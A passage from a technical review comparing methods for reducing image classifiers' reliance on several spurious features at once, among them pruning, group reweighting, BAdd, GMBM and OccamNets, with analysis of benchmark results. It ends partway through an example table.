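A unit can also mix shape with colour when colour is the only bias, but each additional bias makes a unit less likely to respond to shape alone. If each bias affected half of the units at random, one bias would leave half of them unaffected and two would leave a quarter.

This explanation remains a conjecture. Nahon and colleagues warned that bias information may be spread over many units, so switching off units only in the last internal layer would probably fail. But neither they nor De Moura Matos and colleagues measured how many units respond to both colours. With one colour, removing whole units worked about as well as removing single weights, so mixing can't have been a serious obstacle in that case. Nahon and colleagues didn't report this comparison for two colours.

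A shortage of examples explains part of the failure. On double-conflicting digits, FFW scored 35.9% with unbiased data, while BISE scored 7.7% with about 30 such images to learn from. FFW also had finer gates, one for each weight, and a stronger penalty, so the data may not account for the whole difference. FFW's score was still low, so more examples for choosing the gates would probably not be enough.

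### What finetuning contributes

On Multi-Color MNIST, pruning raised BISE's unbiased accuracy by 2.1 points, and finetuning then raised it by another 10.3. De Moura Matos and colleagues do not report finetuning the original, unpruned network with the same reweighted loss for the same 50 epochs. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether pruning made the finetuning more effective or contributed anything to the final accuracy.

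One reason to suspect this is that Kim and colleagues reached 37.1% on double-conflicting digits with group weights and no pruning. But their plain training also did much better than the plain training here, so the final scores aren't directly comparable.

In other experiments, the role of finetuning seems to depend on the strength of the bias. When BISE removes units, the remaining layers receive inputs different from those they were trained on. De Moura Matos and colleagues updated only the running averages used to rescale the units' outputs. On BiasedMNIST with a 99.7% match, this raised accuracy from 90.8% to 94.0%, more than half of the gain from full finetuning. Much of the gain from finetuning in this setting may therefore come from adjusting to the missing units.

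With a 99.9% match, the subnetwork must have learned most of its ability during finetuning, because it could barely read digits before. Finetuning also produced the improvement on Corrupted-CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has its own type of corruption, such as fog. When 99.5% of training images had their class's usual corruption, accuracy was 22.0% with plain training, 21.9% after pruning and 34.2% after finetuning.

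### A comparison with the unpruned network

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports the missing comparison, but for a different method and a single bias. The method, PRUSC, uses no bias labels. It assumes that images with the same spurious attribute end up close together in a network's last internal layer.

1. PRUSC sorts the training images into eight clusters according to their position in that layer. In a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, each cluster consisted almost entirely of one gender.
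2. It selects about a tenth of the images, with equal numbers for each label. These include every image that landed in a cluster dominated by another label, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. The rest come evenly from the other clusters.
3. It trains a gate for each weight. The loss rewards correct predictions and a small subnetwork, and a third term, the contrastive loss, breaks up the clusters. It pulls together images that share a label but come from different clusters, and pushes apart images from the same cluster.
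4. It finetunes the subnetwork on the selected images for two to five epochs.

The table shows results for blond hair with gender as the bias. Worst-group accuracy under plain training was about 50%.

| Treatment | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| pruning only | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| finetuning the unpruned network | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| pruning, then finetuning | 89.6% | 90.1% |
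| pruning without the contrastive loss, then finetuning | 41.8% | 91.5% |

All three finetuned versions used the same selected images. Finetuning alone gave an improvement of about 29 points, and pruning first added another 11. But pruning without the contrastive loss gave a far worse result than not pruning at all, apparently because it removed weights that finetuning needed.

In Le and colleagues' results, the subnetwork did no better than the whole network until they finetuned it. These results don't show, as they conclude, that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only the intended features, but they do suggest that the right subnetwork is a better starting point for finetuning. The table doesn't include the spread across runs, and we would need a similar test with two independent biases to draw any conclusion about Multi-Color MNIST.

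PRUSC may also help when a group has no training examples. In a set of skin images, many benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, but no malignant case did. To test the missing group, Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant test images. PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy from 34.4% to 75.1%.

### Seven attributes in CelebA

Le and colleagues also tested the blond-hair classifier on seven attributes that might act as biases. For each attribute, the table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and that attribute. GroupDRO had labels for gender only.

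| Attribute | Plain training | GroupDRO | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 50.2% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| no beard | 37.5% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| heavy make-up | 79.6% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| lipstick | 79.4% | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| young | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| pale skin | 83.5% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| big nose | 85.8% | 89.2% | 89.4% |

PRUSC improved accuracy on the worst group for six of the seven attributes without labels for any of them. For the seventh, age, accuracy on older people who weren't blond fell from 90.9% to 81.4%, perhaps because grey or white hair can look blond and the classifier had previously used signs of age to tell it from blond hair. GroupDRO also lowered accuracy on this group, to 84.5%.

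The six improvements are less independent than they look, because beards, make-up and lipstick are all closely tied to gender. GroupDRO made similar gains on all three using only gender labels. The test set has only 64 blond people with beards, presumably nearly all of them among its 285 blond men. PRUSC classified 59 of the 64 correctly, compared with 24 for plain training, but this largely repeats the gender result. In Multi-Color MNIST the colours are independent, so correcting for one does not help with the others.

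Le and colleagues also scored each attribute separately. Seven yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours make 256 combinations, but none of the published scores isolates people who contradict several biases at once, which is the kind of group where BISE failed with two colours.

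## Training against every known bias at once

Pruned networks still misread most Multi-Color MNIST digits when both colours conflicted with the biases. Training can instead treat all the known biases together. In photographs with two known biases, this has raised accuracy on images that contradict both from well below chance to more than 80%. Simple reweighting by group achieves much of that gain. Accuracy on ordinary images usually falls by several points in exchange.

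### Weighting groups by their gradients

Kim and colleagues' method needs a label for every bias on every training image. It sorts the images into 2^D groups, where D is the number of biases. Two images belong to the same group if they align with the same biases, regardless of their class. In their experiments, GroupDRO also splits the groups by class, which makes 40 groups instead of 4 on Multi-Color MNIST.

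Each group then has the same classification task but different misleading cues. If the network starts to use a shortcut, its loss falls in the groups aligned with that bias and rises in the groups that conflict with it. Only the intended feature lowers the loss in every group. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each group's loss as a separate objective and look for a Pareto optimum, a point where no group's loss can be reduced without increasing another's.

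Finding such a point in a neural network is intractable, so the method aims for a condition that every Pareto optimum meets when the losses are smooth:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … = 0

Each g is the gradient of one group's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest as the network's parameters change. Each w is a group's weight, and the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. An older algorithm called MGDA (multiple-gradient descent) picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the combined gradient isn't zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers every group's loss.

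Suppose a network has only two parameters, its reliance on a shortcut and its reliance on the intended feature. Loss on the aligned group falls fastest in the direction (3, 3), which increases both. Loss on the double-conflicting group falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1), which reduces reliance on the shortcut and increases reliance on the feature. The second vector is shorter because the network has memorised the few images in that group, so their loss is already low.

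| Weight on the double-conflicting group | Change in reliance on shortcut | Change in reliance on feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | +1.2 |

Giving the memorised group a weight of 0.9 produces the shortest combined step, because that group's own gradient is short. This step reduces the reliance on the shortcut and lowers the loss of both groups, whereas equal weights would increase the reliance. GroupDRO weights the groups the opposite way, moving weight towards the group with the highest training loss.

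Kim and colleagues choose the group weights to minimise

weighted sum of group losses + λ × (length of combined gradient)²

Training updates the network's parameters to minimise only the weighted sum of group losses. On MultiCelebA, the group weights change once every ten steps. The multiplier λ starts at zero and grows as long as the combined gradient is nonzero. The loss term also shifts weight towards groups with a low loss, because this makes the sum smaller.

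The double-conflicting group in MultiCelebA needs attention despite having the lowest training loss. The network memorises the group's few images, so its test accuracy is the worst of any group. Giving more weight to a loss close to zero can't do much by itself, so the benefit probably comes from giving the other groups less weight, as in the example. Kim and colleagues also argue that a small combined gradient goes with a flat region of the loss, where networks tend to generalise better. When they weakened the gradient term, the loss did become more sharply curved.

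They describe the result as minimising the loss of the worst group, but the rule favours the groups that already have the lowest training loss. The description fits only if the group with the lowest training loss also has the worst test accuracy. This is common when a group is tiny, but they don't prove that it always holds.

### Results on MultiCelebA

In MultiCelebA, gender and age each match the cheekbone label in 95.3% of the training images, and in 0.22% of the images neither does. Kim and colleagues chose these two biases after checking that a network trained only on images where both match the label learned gender and age more easily than cheekbones.

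The table gives gender first in each pair. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Aligned-conflicting | Conflicting-aligned | Conflicting-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 97.0% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% |
| last-layer retraining | 85.5% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% |
| LfF | 81.9% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% |
| GroupDRO | 83.5% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| subsampling | 80.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
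| reweighting | 83.4% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | 84.3% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

The new method has the best double-conflicting accuracy, but reweighting with fixed weights already achieves about 60 of the 64 points gained over plain training. Its score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across three runs, so the 3.9-point lead is uncertain. LfF, which uses no bias labels, reached 71.5%, compared with 5.1% on Multi-Color MNIST, so its failure with two colours doesn't reliably predict how it will do with other pairs of biases.

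Last-layer retraining scored only 28.5% on the double-conflicting group, and a shortage of balanced images can't be the whole reason. The smallest combination of label and biases has 40 images, so a balanced set contains about 320. Subsampling, which trains a whole network on a set of that size starting from ImageNet weights, scored 78.0% on the same group. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that the features a network learns from heavily biased data may not be good enough to train a new output layer on.

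The gain comes with a drop in accuracy from 97.0% to 84.3% on images skewed like the training set, or about five times as many errors. Kim and colleagues' network scores between 82% and 85% in all four groups, so that range may be how accurately it can classify cheekbones without using gender and age. If so, the lost accuracy came from the biases, and any method that stops using them will lose it too.

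Kim and colleagues also tested the parts of their weight rule separately. Average accuracy over the four groups was 79.2% with equal, fixed weights and 77.3% with weights chosen by the loss term alone, so favouring low-loss groups did not help by itself. The gradient term alone, which is the older MGDA algorithm, reached 82.3%, and the full rule reached 82.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from how the gradients are combined, and the new rule improves on MGDA by only 0.6 percentage points.

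The grouping also mattered. When Kim and colleagues split the groups by label as well, their method's average fell from 82.9% to 79.2%. But switching GroupDRO to the four-group scheme raised its average only from 78.4% to 78.8% and lowered its double-conflicting accuracy from 74.6% to 71.8%.

On UrbanCars, the method correctly classified 87.6% of images in which both cues were misleading, compared with 80.0% for reweighting and 75.2% for GroupDRO. On Multi-Color MNIST, however, GroupDRO did better on such images, with 52.3% accuracy compared with the method's 48.1%.

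### Testing with a third and a fourth bias

Kim and colleagues also tested networks on biases that had no labels during training. They first added whether the mouth was slightly open, then whether the person was smiling. The table shows accuracy on faces that contradict every bias listed.

| Method | Gender and age | Also mouth | Also smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 19.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
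| GroupDRO | 74.6% | 61.4% | 29.6% |
| reweighting | 78.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 82.6% | 70.0% | 43.1% |

They present the 70.0% as evidence that the method scales beyond two biases. But the network trained with labels for only two, so the result tests how much harm the others do when left untreated. Treating gender and age clearly helped on faces that contradicted all three biases. On faces that contradicted all four, accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

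The published scores leave out faces on which only the mouth is misleading. On UrbanCars, partial fixes did harm on the images that contradicted only the untreated bias. The scores omit the equivalent faces, so they can't rule out the same effect here.

Smiling is also a doubtful example of a bias. A smile lifts the cheeks, so the people who labelled CelebA may have been more likely to see high cheekbones in a smiling face. If so, the correlation between smiling and high cheekbones is partly due to what the label means.

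A lack of images limits the number of biases that can be added more than computing time does. The method computes separate gradients for the groups only at some steps, so one pass through the training data rose only from 67 seconds with 4 groups to 82 seconds with 8 and 113 seconds with 16. Even among CelebA's 40 attributes, Kim and colleagues had trouble finding more than five that were linked to the label without duplicating one another.

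### One output layer for each kind of change

Li, Evtimov and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble for people who can name the biases but have no bias labels for their training images. For each bias, it needs an augmentation that alters the cue. On UrbanCars, one augmentation puts a car and its accompanying object onto a background from the other class. Another keeps the background and replaces the object. Both use masks that outline the car and the object so that the method can cut them out.

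The obvious approach is to train a single classifier on all the altered images. But augmentations can work against each other, as when repainting an image makes a watermark stand out. Last Layer Ensemble therefore keeps them apart:

1. A shared network converts each image into features.
2. Several output layers use those features. Each learns from one kind of image, which on UrbanCars means unaltered images, images with a new background or images with a new object.
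3. Another layer, the shift classifier, learns to tell which kind of image it is looking at. Its errors don't change the shared network, which might otherwise learn more about the misleading cues.
4. For a new image, the shift classifier's probabilities set how much each output layer contributes to the prediction.

On UrbanCars this lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 97.6% to 96.7%, but it reduced the background gap from 15.3 points to 2.1, the object gap from 11.2 to 2.7, and the both-cues gap from 69.2 to 5.9.

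Each augmentation changes only one cue, but applying them to the original data still produces many double-conflicting images. The object already contradicts the car type in 5% of the originals, and swapping the background of one of these images will usually make the background wrong too. About 4.75% of the images with new backgrounds should therefore be double-conflicting, compared with 0.25% of the originals.

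The ablation suggests that the method depends more on training the shared network than on the output layers it is named for. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues froze the shared network and trained only the layers on top, the both-cues gap was 43.3 points. Letting the shift classifier change the shared features did little harm, with a gap of 7.7 points.

Their result also depended on information most people won't have. UrbanCars comes with masks because the researchers assembled its images from cut-out pieces. They also used labels for both biases on the validation images to decide when to stop training.

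ImageNet was a harder test because its images lack such masks, so Li, Evtimov and colleagues used an automatic tool to separate objects from backgrounds. They treated three biases (watermark, texture and background) and trained only the final layers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each version lost when a cue changed. "Renditions" are images such as paintings and cartoons of the same objects.

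| Version | Watermark | Repainted texture | Renditions | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no augmentation | 25.4 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| one output layer for all augmentations | 6.7 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| several layers, no shift classifier | 17.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| full method | 6.2 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Ordinary accuracy stayed close to 76% in every row. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 10 points with the full method, compared with 30 points without augmentation. The method also reduced all of these losses in two larger networks, which had learned their features by filling in hidden parts of images.

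A single output layer removed most of the loss caused by the watermark. Separate layers helped more with texture and background, but only when the shift classifier chose between them. Averaging the layers instead brought back much of the dependence on the watermark.

The tests for watermarks and repainted texture alter images much as the training augmentations do. The renditions better test whether the network relies less on texture in general, because no augmentation produced them. On the renditions, the full method improved on training without augmentation by only 1.3 points, and the single output layer did better than the full method. Last Layer Ensemble is therefore most convincing when the augmentation closely matches the change expected after deployment.

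### Supplying the bias during training

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *BAdd*, give the network the misleading information directly, so that it doesn't have to learn this from the images. They start from a problem they observed in plain training. Once a network has learned a shortcut, training on a conflicting image moves it away from the shortcut. That raises the loss on the aligned images, which are far more numerous, and training on them soon moves the network back. On digits with one planted colour bias, the loss on aligned images spiked repeatedly.

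BAdd works in three steps:

1. Train a separate network to recognise the biases, such as the colours.
2. Train the main network. For every image, add the bias network's features to the main network's features just before the output layer.
3. Drop the bias features and retrain the output layer on the main network's features alone.

This can work because the main network can reduce the loss by learning shapes but not by learning the colour again. Suppose images of one colour show the same digit 99% of the time. The best prediction from colour alone gives that digit a probability of 0.99. Each aligned image then pulls the digit's score up with a strength of 0.01, and each conflicting image pulls it down with a strength of 0.99. There are 99 aligned images for every conflicting one, so the pulls cancel.

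The last step uses the main features without the bias features, so it works only if the main network has ignored the colour. To check this, Sarridis and colleagues gave each test digit ten different background colours and compared the features, with a similarity of 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. After training on data with a 99.9% match, the average similarity was 0.97 with BAdd and 0.42 with plain training. They ran this check with only one colour bias.

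BAdd's score depends heavily on how the bias features enter the network. In the same setting, it scored 91.7% when it added the bias features to the main ones, but 36.5% when it placed them alongside as extra inputs to the output layer. Addition probably works better because the output layer has to use the same weights for both sets of features, so it can't ignore the bias features while using the main ones.

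BAdd needs bias labels to train the bias network, but these can come from another dataset. For example, someone whose photographs lack gender labels could train a gender classifier on a labelled collection and use its features. BAdd also doesn't have to divide the images into a group for every combination of biases.

On UrbanCars, BAdd had an ordinary accuracy of 91.0% and a both-cues gap of 3.9 points. Sarridis and colleagues also tested gender classification on the unmodified CelebA, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the biases. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.1% on people who contradicted the lipstick bias, and from 86.7% to 92.7% on those who contradicted the make-up bias. These scores cover each bias separately, so they don't show BAdd's accuracy on people who contradicted both.

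### A gradient penalty and "provable invariance"

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, extended the idea in a method called GMBM (Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation). It trains a separate encoder for each bias and needs labels for every known bias during training. Its first stage adds a weighted mixture of the encoders' features to the main features:

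h′ = h + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Here h is the main network's features, and each b is the features from one encoder. For each image, a bias gets a larger weight when its features point in a similar direction to h. The weights are positive and sum to one. With two biases, the formula keeps each weight between about 0.12 and 0.88, so both always contribute to the mixture.

In the second stage, GMBM stops adding the bias features and finetunes the main network with a penalty. For each bias, it removes the part of b that points in the same direction as h and calls the remainder l. It then minimises

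classification loss + 0.01 × sum over biases of (gradient with respect to h · l)²

The dot product measures how quickly the loss would change if h moved in the direction l. The penalty therefore discourages the network from being sensitive to small movements in that direction.

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on digits with a planted background colour and a planted digit colour. Sarridis and colleagues call the dataset FB-Biased-MNIST, and Dwivedi and colleagues call it FB-CMNIST. The first column of the table gives the percentage of training images in which each colour matched the digit.

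| Match in training | Plain training | Best method before BAdd | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 57.9% | 66.0% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 25.5% | 42.0% | 69.5% | 74.6% |

In the test images, each colour matches the digit only 10% of the time. If the colours vary independently, neither colour matches the digit in 81% of the test images, so a method can't get a high score by relying on one colour in place of the other.

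The results at 99% are impressive given how few training images contradict the colour biases. If the two colours are independent, only about six of the 60,000 images would contradict both biases, and about 1,200 would contradict exactly one. The network probably learned shapes mainly from those 1,200, because their background colour and digit colour indicate different digits, so colour alone can't determine the answer.

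GMBM's lead over BAdd is less certain than it looks in the table. The scores for every earlier method are identical in the two papers, so Dwivedi and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of rerunning the methods. They give no spread for GMBM's accuracy, while BAdd's had a standard deviation of 2.5 points at 99%. The two papers also describe different networks for the digits, one with seven layers and the other with four convolutional layers.

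Whether GMBM or BAdd scores higher on CelebA depends on which paper's figures are used. For people who contradict the lipstick bias, Dwivedi and colleagues report 94.5% for GMBM and 93.0% for BAdd, but Sarridis and colleagues had reported 95.1% for BAdd. For make-up, Dwivedi and colleagues report 92.0% for GMBM and 91.0% for BAdd, but Sarridis and colleagues had reported 92.7% for BAdd. The two papers used different test images, so these results don't establish that either method is better.

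GMBM had a clearer lead in one test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The model had to identify a person's gender when sports equipment and kitchen objects were misleading. Accuracy on images that contradicted the sports bias was 64.6% with plain training, 77.8% with BAdd and 83.9% with GMBM. For kitchen objects, BAdd and GMBM were about equally accurate.

Dwivedi and colleagues say the penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all the known biases, meaning it can be proved that changing a bias won't change the prediction. They give no proof, and the formula doesn't guarantee invariance.

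The penalty has a weight of 0.01 and competes with the classification loss, so it may still be above zero when training ends. Even a penalty of exactly zero would cover only tiny movements around the training images in particular directions, but changing a digit's colour can move its features a long way and in other directions.

The penalty can also be close to zero when the shortcut gives the right answer, because the gradient shrinks when the network is confident and correct. In a classifier with two labels, the gradient at 99.9% confidence in the right label is a thousandth of its maximum for the same output weights, and squaring it leaves a millionth. If a network confidently classified an aligned image correctly from its colour alone, the penalty on that image would be almost zero, even though changing the colour could reverse the answer. The penalty has more effect on conflicting images,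 but those are rare.

Finally, the penalty does not measure the part of the bias features that the main features share. If the main network copied an encoder, so that h equalled b, then l and the penalty would both be zero, even though this is the case in which the network depends most on the bias.

The penalty may still help in practice, but the accuracy results don't separate the two stages, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds to the first. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that gender remained partly entangled with make-up on CelebA, where GMBM's amplification score was barely lower than plain training's. The method reduces dependence on known biases in these tests, but they don't establish invariance.

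### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on which labels are available.

| What is available | What to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| labels for every known bias | reweighting, then Kim and colleagues' method or domain-independent training | every group needs training images |
| bias labels only in another dataset | BAdd | the bias network must also work on the new images |
| known biases without labels | Last Layer Ensemble | needs a realistic way to alter each cue |
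| labels for only some biases | label a sample for the others before treating any | a partial fix can do harm where an untreated bias is misleading |
| no list of biases | search for biases, then choose again | the search may miss some |

Reweighting should be tried first because it takes little compute and provides a baseline for the other methods. GroupDRO did worse than fixed weights on images that contradict both biases in MultiCelebA and UrbanCars, so the more complicated method isn't always safer. Last-layer retraining is worth trying only with a balanced set that has many more images contradicting both biases than the training data for these two datasets.

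Biases are still difficult to treat without labels or a reliable list of them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues gave LfF a second biased network, hoping that each would find a different bias. On UrbanCars, the gaps were 15.6 points for background, 12.7 for object and 71.2 for both cues, slightly worse than with plain training. On CelebA with gender and age biases, *BiasEdit* reports that one earlier method scored 34.8% on the worst group, 12 points below plain training.

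Asking a language model to name the bias is not a safe substitute either. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested corrections to classifiers built on pretrained models. On UrbanCars, every method that relied on a language model to identify the bias did worse than the uncorrected classifier on all four measures. The study's own method reached 81.2% on the worst combination of background and object, 42.5 points above the uncorrected classifier.

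As the number of biases grows, methods that weight groups soon have too few images for some combinations. BAdd and GMBM don't divide the images into such groups, and GMBM needs only one more encoder for each new bias. They are therefore the more natural choice for four or five biases, but the tests described here used labels for only two. Last Layer Ensemble has treated three at once, on ImageNet. Choosing any method for more than three biases means extrapolating from these results.

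How much ordinary accuracy to give up depends on how often the biases will mislead the model after deployment. Suppose a treatment loses a points on ordinary images and gains b points on images that contradict both biases. If all errors cost the same, it breaks even with plain training when the double-conflicting images added to the ordinary mix make up this share of the total:

a / (a + b)

The table applies this to UrbanCars.

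| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with both cues wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 97.6% | 28.4% | – |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 75.2% | 11% |
| reweighting | 93.4% | 80.0% | 8% |
| BAdd | 91.0% | 87.1% | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | 91.8% | 87.6% | 9% |
| domain-independent training | 89.0% | 89.4% | 12% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 90.8% | 1% |

If good masks are available, Last Layer Ensemble is clearly the best choice here, because it loses so little accuracy. Among the methods that use bias labels, the older domain-independent training is the most accurate when both cues are wrong, yet neither Kim and colleagues nor Sarridis and colleagues included it in their UrbanCars comparisons. The test set has at most a few hundred images of this kind, so differences of two or three points aren't enough to rank the last four methods.

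For Kim and colleagues' method on MultiCelebA, the break-even share is 17%, because the loss of ordinary accuracy is larger. The right threshold is lower if errors on rare groups do more harm than other errors, as they might in a medical test. It also changes if many new images contradict just one bias.

Published scores also come from different training runs and sometimes different networks, so it is better to compare a few candidates on the same data, with the same network and the same tuning effort. *VB-Mitigator* (2025) is an open-source framework for such comparisons and includes UrbanCars and FB-Biased-MNIST. The validation set should have labels for every known bias, even if the training set has none. Kim and colleagues used such labels to tune their method on photographs, and Last Layer Ensemble's results on UrbanCars also depended on them.

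## Choosing test data and scores for several biases

Comparing candidates on the same data helps only if the data and scores can show which biases a model still uses. Datasets with more than two biases reveal failures that two-bias datasets miss, but they aren't necessarily more realistic. Scores can also conflict. On one dataset, the most accurate model scores worst on a common measure of bias amplification.

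### A digit dataset with six biases

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) uses a version of Biased MNIST with six biases. De Moura Matos and colleagues call it BiasedMNISTv2 and note that BISE has yet to be tested on it. Each image is a five-by-five grid with a digit in one cell. The biases are the digit's size and colour, the background texture's type and colour, and the identity and colour of the letters that appear alongside the digit.

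Each bias matches the digit in 95% of the 50,000 training images and in 10% of the 10,000 test images, which is the rate expected by chance. If the biases are independent given the digit, the expected counts are as follows.

| Biases the image contradicts | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,755 | 0 |
| 1 | 11,607 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,527 | 12 |
| 3 | 107 | 146 |
| 4 | 4 | 984 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3,543 |
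| 6 | 0.001 | 5,314 |

About 89% of the test images contradict at least five biases, and the training set probably contains no such image. To do well, a model must apply what it learned from images with one or two wrong cues to images where nearly every cue is wrong.

This is hard for methods that depend on group weights. If BISE's rule for two colours were extended to six biases, an image that contradicts four of them would get about 130,000 times the weight of one that matches all six. Shrestha and colleagues put images in the same group only if they shared the digit and the value of every bias. With ten values per bias, there are ten million possible groups for 50,000 images.

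| Method | Uses bias labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| plain training | no | 36.8% |
| reweighting | yes | 37.7% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 19.2% |
| PGI | yes | 48.6% |
| OccamNet | no | 65.0% |
| OccamNet with PGI | yes | 69.6% |

PGI (Predictive Group Invariance) pushes a network to make similar predictions for the easy and hard groups within a class. OccamNet changes the network itself so that it can stop at an early layer when an image is easy, and adds a penalty that discourages it from using many parts of the image. Its accuracy fell to 35.9% without the early exits and to 48.2% without the penalty.

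GroupDRO did far worse than plain training here, although it was among the best methods on Multi-Color MNIST, which has two biases. The two tests also used different networks, but the Multi-Color MNIST results showed no sign of this failure.

Shrestha and colleagues also report accuracy separately for images aligned with each bias and images that conflict with it:

| Bias | Plain training | PGI | OccamNet |
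|---|---|---|---|
| digit size | 87.2 / 31.3 | 91.9 / 43.8 | 94.6 / 61.7 |
| digit colour | 78.5 / 32.1 | 84.8 / 44.6 | 96.3 / 61.5 |
| texture | 76.1 / 32.4 | 79.5 / 45.1 | 81.6 / 63.1 |
| texture colour | 41.9 / 36.3 | 51.3 / 48.3 | 66.8 / 64.8 |
| letters | 46.7 / 35.7 | 67.2 / 46.5 | 64.7 / 65.1 |
| letter colour | 45.7 / 35.9 | 55.8 / 47.9 | 64.7 / 65.1 |

(Accuracy in percent, aligned / conflicting.)

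The breakdown shows differences that overall accuracy hides. PGI narrowed five of the six gaps but widened the gap for letters from 11 points to 21. The wider gap isn't necessarily harmful, since accuracy on images with unusual letters also rose. OccamNet closed both letter gaps but left gaps of more than 30 points for the digit's size and colour. This makes sense, because ignoring other parts of the image removes the letters but not the digit's own properties.

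The digit dataset also seems to suit OccamNet unusually well. OccamNet beat plain training by 28.2 points on the digits and by 7.8 points on COCO-on-Places, which combines real objects with misleading backgrounds. On BAR, a set of photographs of people performing actions such as climbing, the gain was only 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 across runs.

Adding biases therefore makes a test better at exposing failures, but all six here have the same strength and were planted by the same process. We can learn little from the dataset about biases that are weak, rare or correlated with each other. The breakdown also covers one bias at a time, so it can't show which pairs interact.

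### Adding biases to the test or variety to the training data

An extra bias in the test data helps to find failures, but in the training data it gives the model another shortcut. Variation that doesn't depend on the label does help in training. Letters in the digit images are a bias if they match the digit 95% of the time, but letters picked at random are clutter that doesn't help the network predict the digit.

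Varying a bias in only some of the images also helps. If a colour matches the digit in 95% of images, recolouring half of the images at random from ten colours raises the share of conflicting images from 5% to 47.5%. With several biases, it is best to randomise each one independently, so that they aren't correlated with each other in the new images.

Comparing training methods and building a reliable model call for different experiments. In a comparison, every method has to use the same biased training set, because otherwise a better score may just reflect better data. For building a reliable model, more varied data may help more than a different training method. But if the same recolouring tool produces both the training and test images, a good score shows only that the model can handle that tool's changes.

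A model may also fail because it has learned too few of the intended features. *IMC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces six image and text datasets in which several causes determine the class, and measures how well a model uses each one. Existing methods for learning features that stay predictive across settings tended to concentrate on particular causes. A bird classifier might ignore the background but rely entirely on the beak, and then fail when a branch hides it. *IMC* tests for this failure, so it complements datasets with several biases but can't replace them.

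### How biases in real data differ

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared benchmark datasets with data that nobody had skewed on purpose. They measure two properties. The magnitude of a bias is how far one of its values, such as "water background", shifts the distribution of labels:

magnitude = KL(label distribution, label distribution given that value)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. With two equally common labels and natural logarithms, a value that goes with one label 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83, while a value that does so 60% of the time has a magnitude of 0.02. The prevalence is the share of examples that have at least one value with a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

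With a threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to a match of about 71%, Kuang and colleagues found a bias prevalence of 100% in the benchmarks. The prevalence was 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, and 15% for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. Bias magnitudes were also lower in the real data.

An invented example shows why the prevalence can be so low. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, 36 men and 4 women have a skateboard. A skateboard is therefore strong evidence that the person is a man. But the other 960 photographs are 48% men, so the absence of a skateboard is almost no evidence of gender. Kuang and colleagues call examples like these 960 bias-neutral. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every picture has a background that suggests one of the two labels.

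They also prove that this applies beyond skateboards. For a yes-or-no bias and a yes-or-no label, both values of the bias can be highly predictive only if the bias is about as common as the label. If both are equally rare, the absence of the bias still predicts little. Benchmarks avoid this by making both values of the bias and both values of the label about equally common.

Kuang and colleagues tested methods that, like LfF, work without bias labels. They found that these methods couldn't handle the more realistic distributions, because such methods depend on nearly every example having a biased feature.

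Suppose a biased network flags every conflicting image and, by mistake, 5% of the others. In a benchmark with 50 conflicting images out of 1,000, about half of the flagged images conflict with the bias. In the skateboard data, only 4 of about 54 flagged images do, so the second network mostly gives extra weight to images that are hard for other reasons. Kuang and colleagues propose an addition to these methods, Debias in Destruction, which improved them at both high and low prevalence.

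Their results don't cover methods that use bias labels, such as reweighting, and come from measuring one bias at a time. The share of images with at least one bias grows with the number of biases. If a dataset had 20 independent biases that each affected 8% of the images, 81% of the images would have at least one. Real data may therefore contain many biases that each affect few images, which is quite different from two biases that affect every image.

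### Four scores on one example

A hypothetical test set of 80 bird photographs covers two biases, background and light, with ten landbirds and ten waterbirds for each combination of the two. In the training data, background and light each matched the bird type 90% of the time, with landbirds usually on land and in daylight. The table shows how many birds each of three models classifies as landbirds.

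| Background and light | Landbirds in training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
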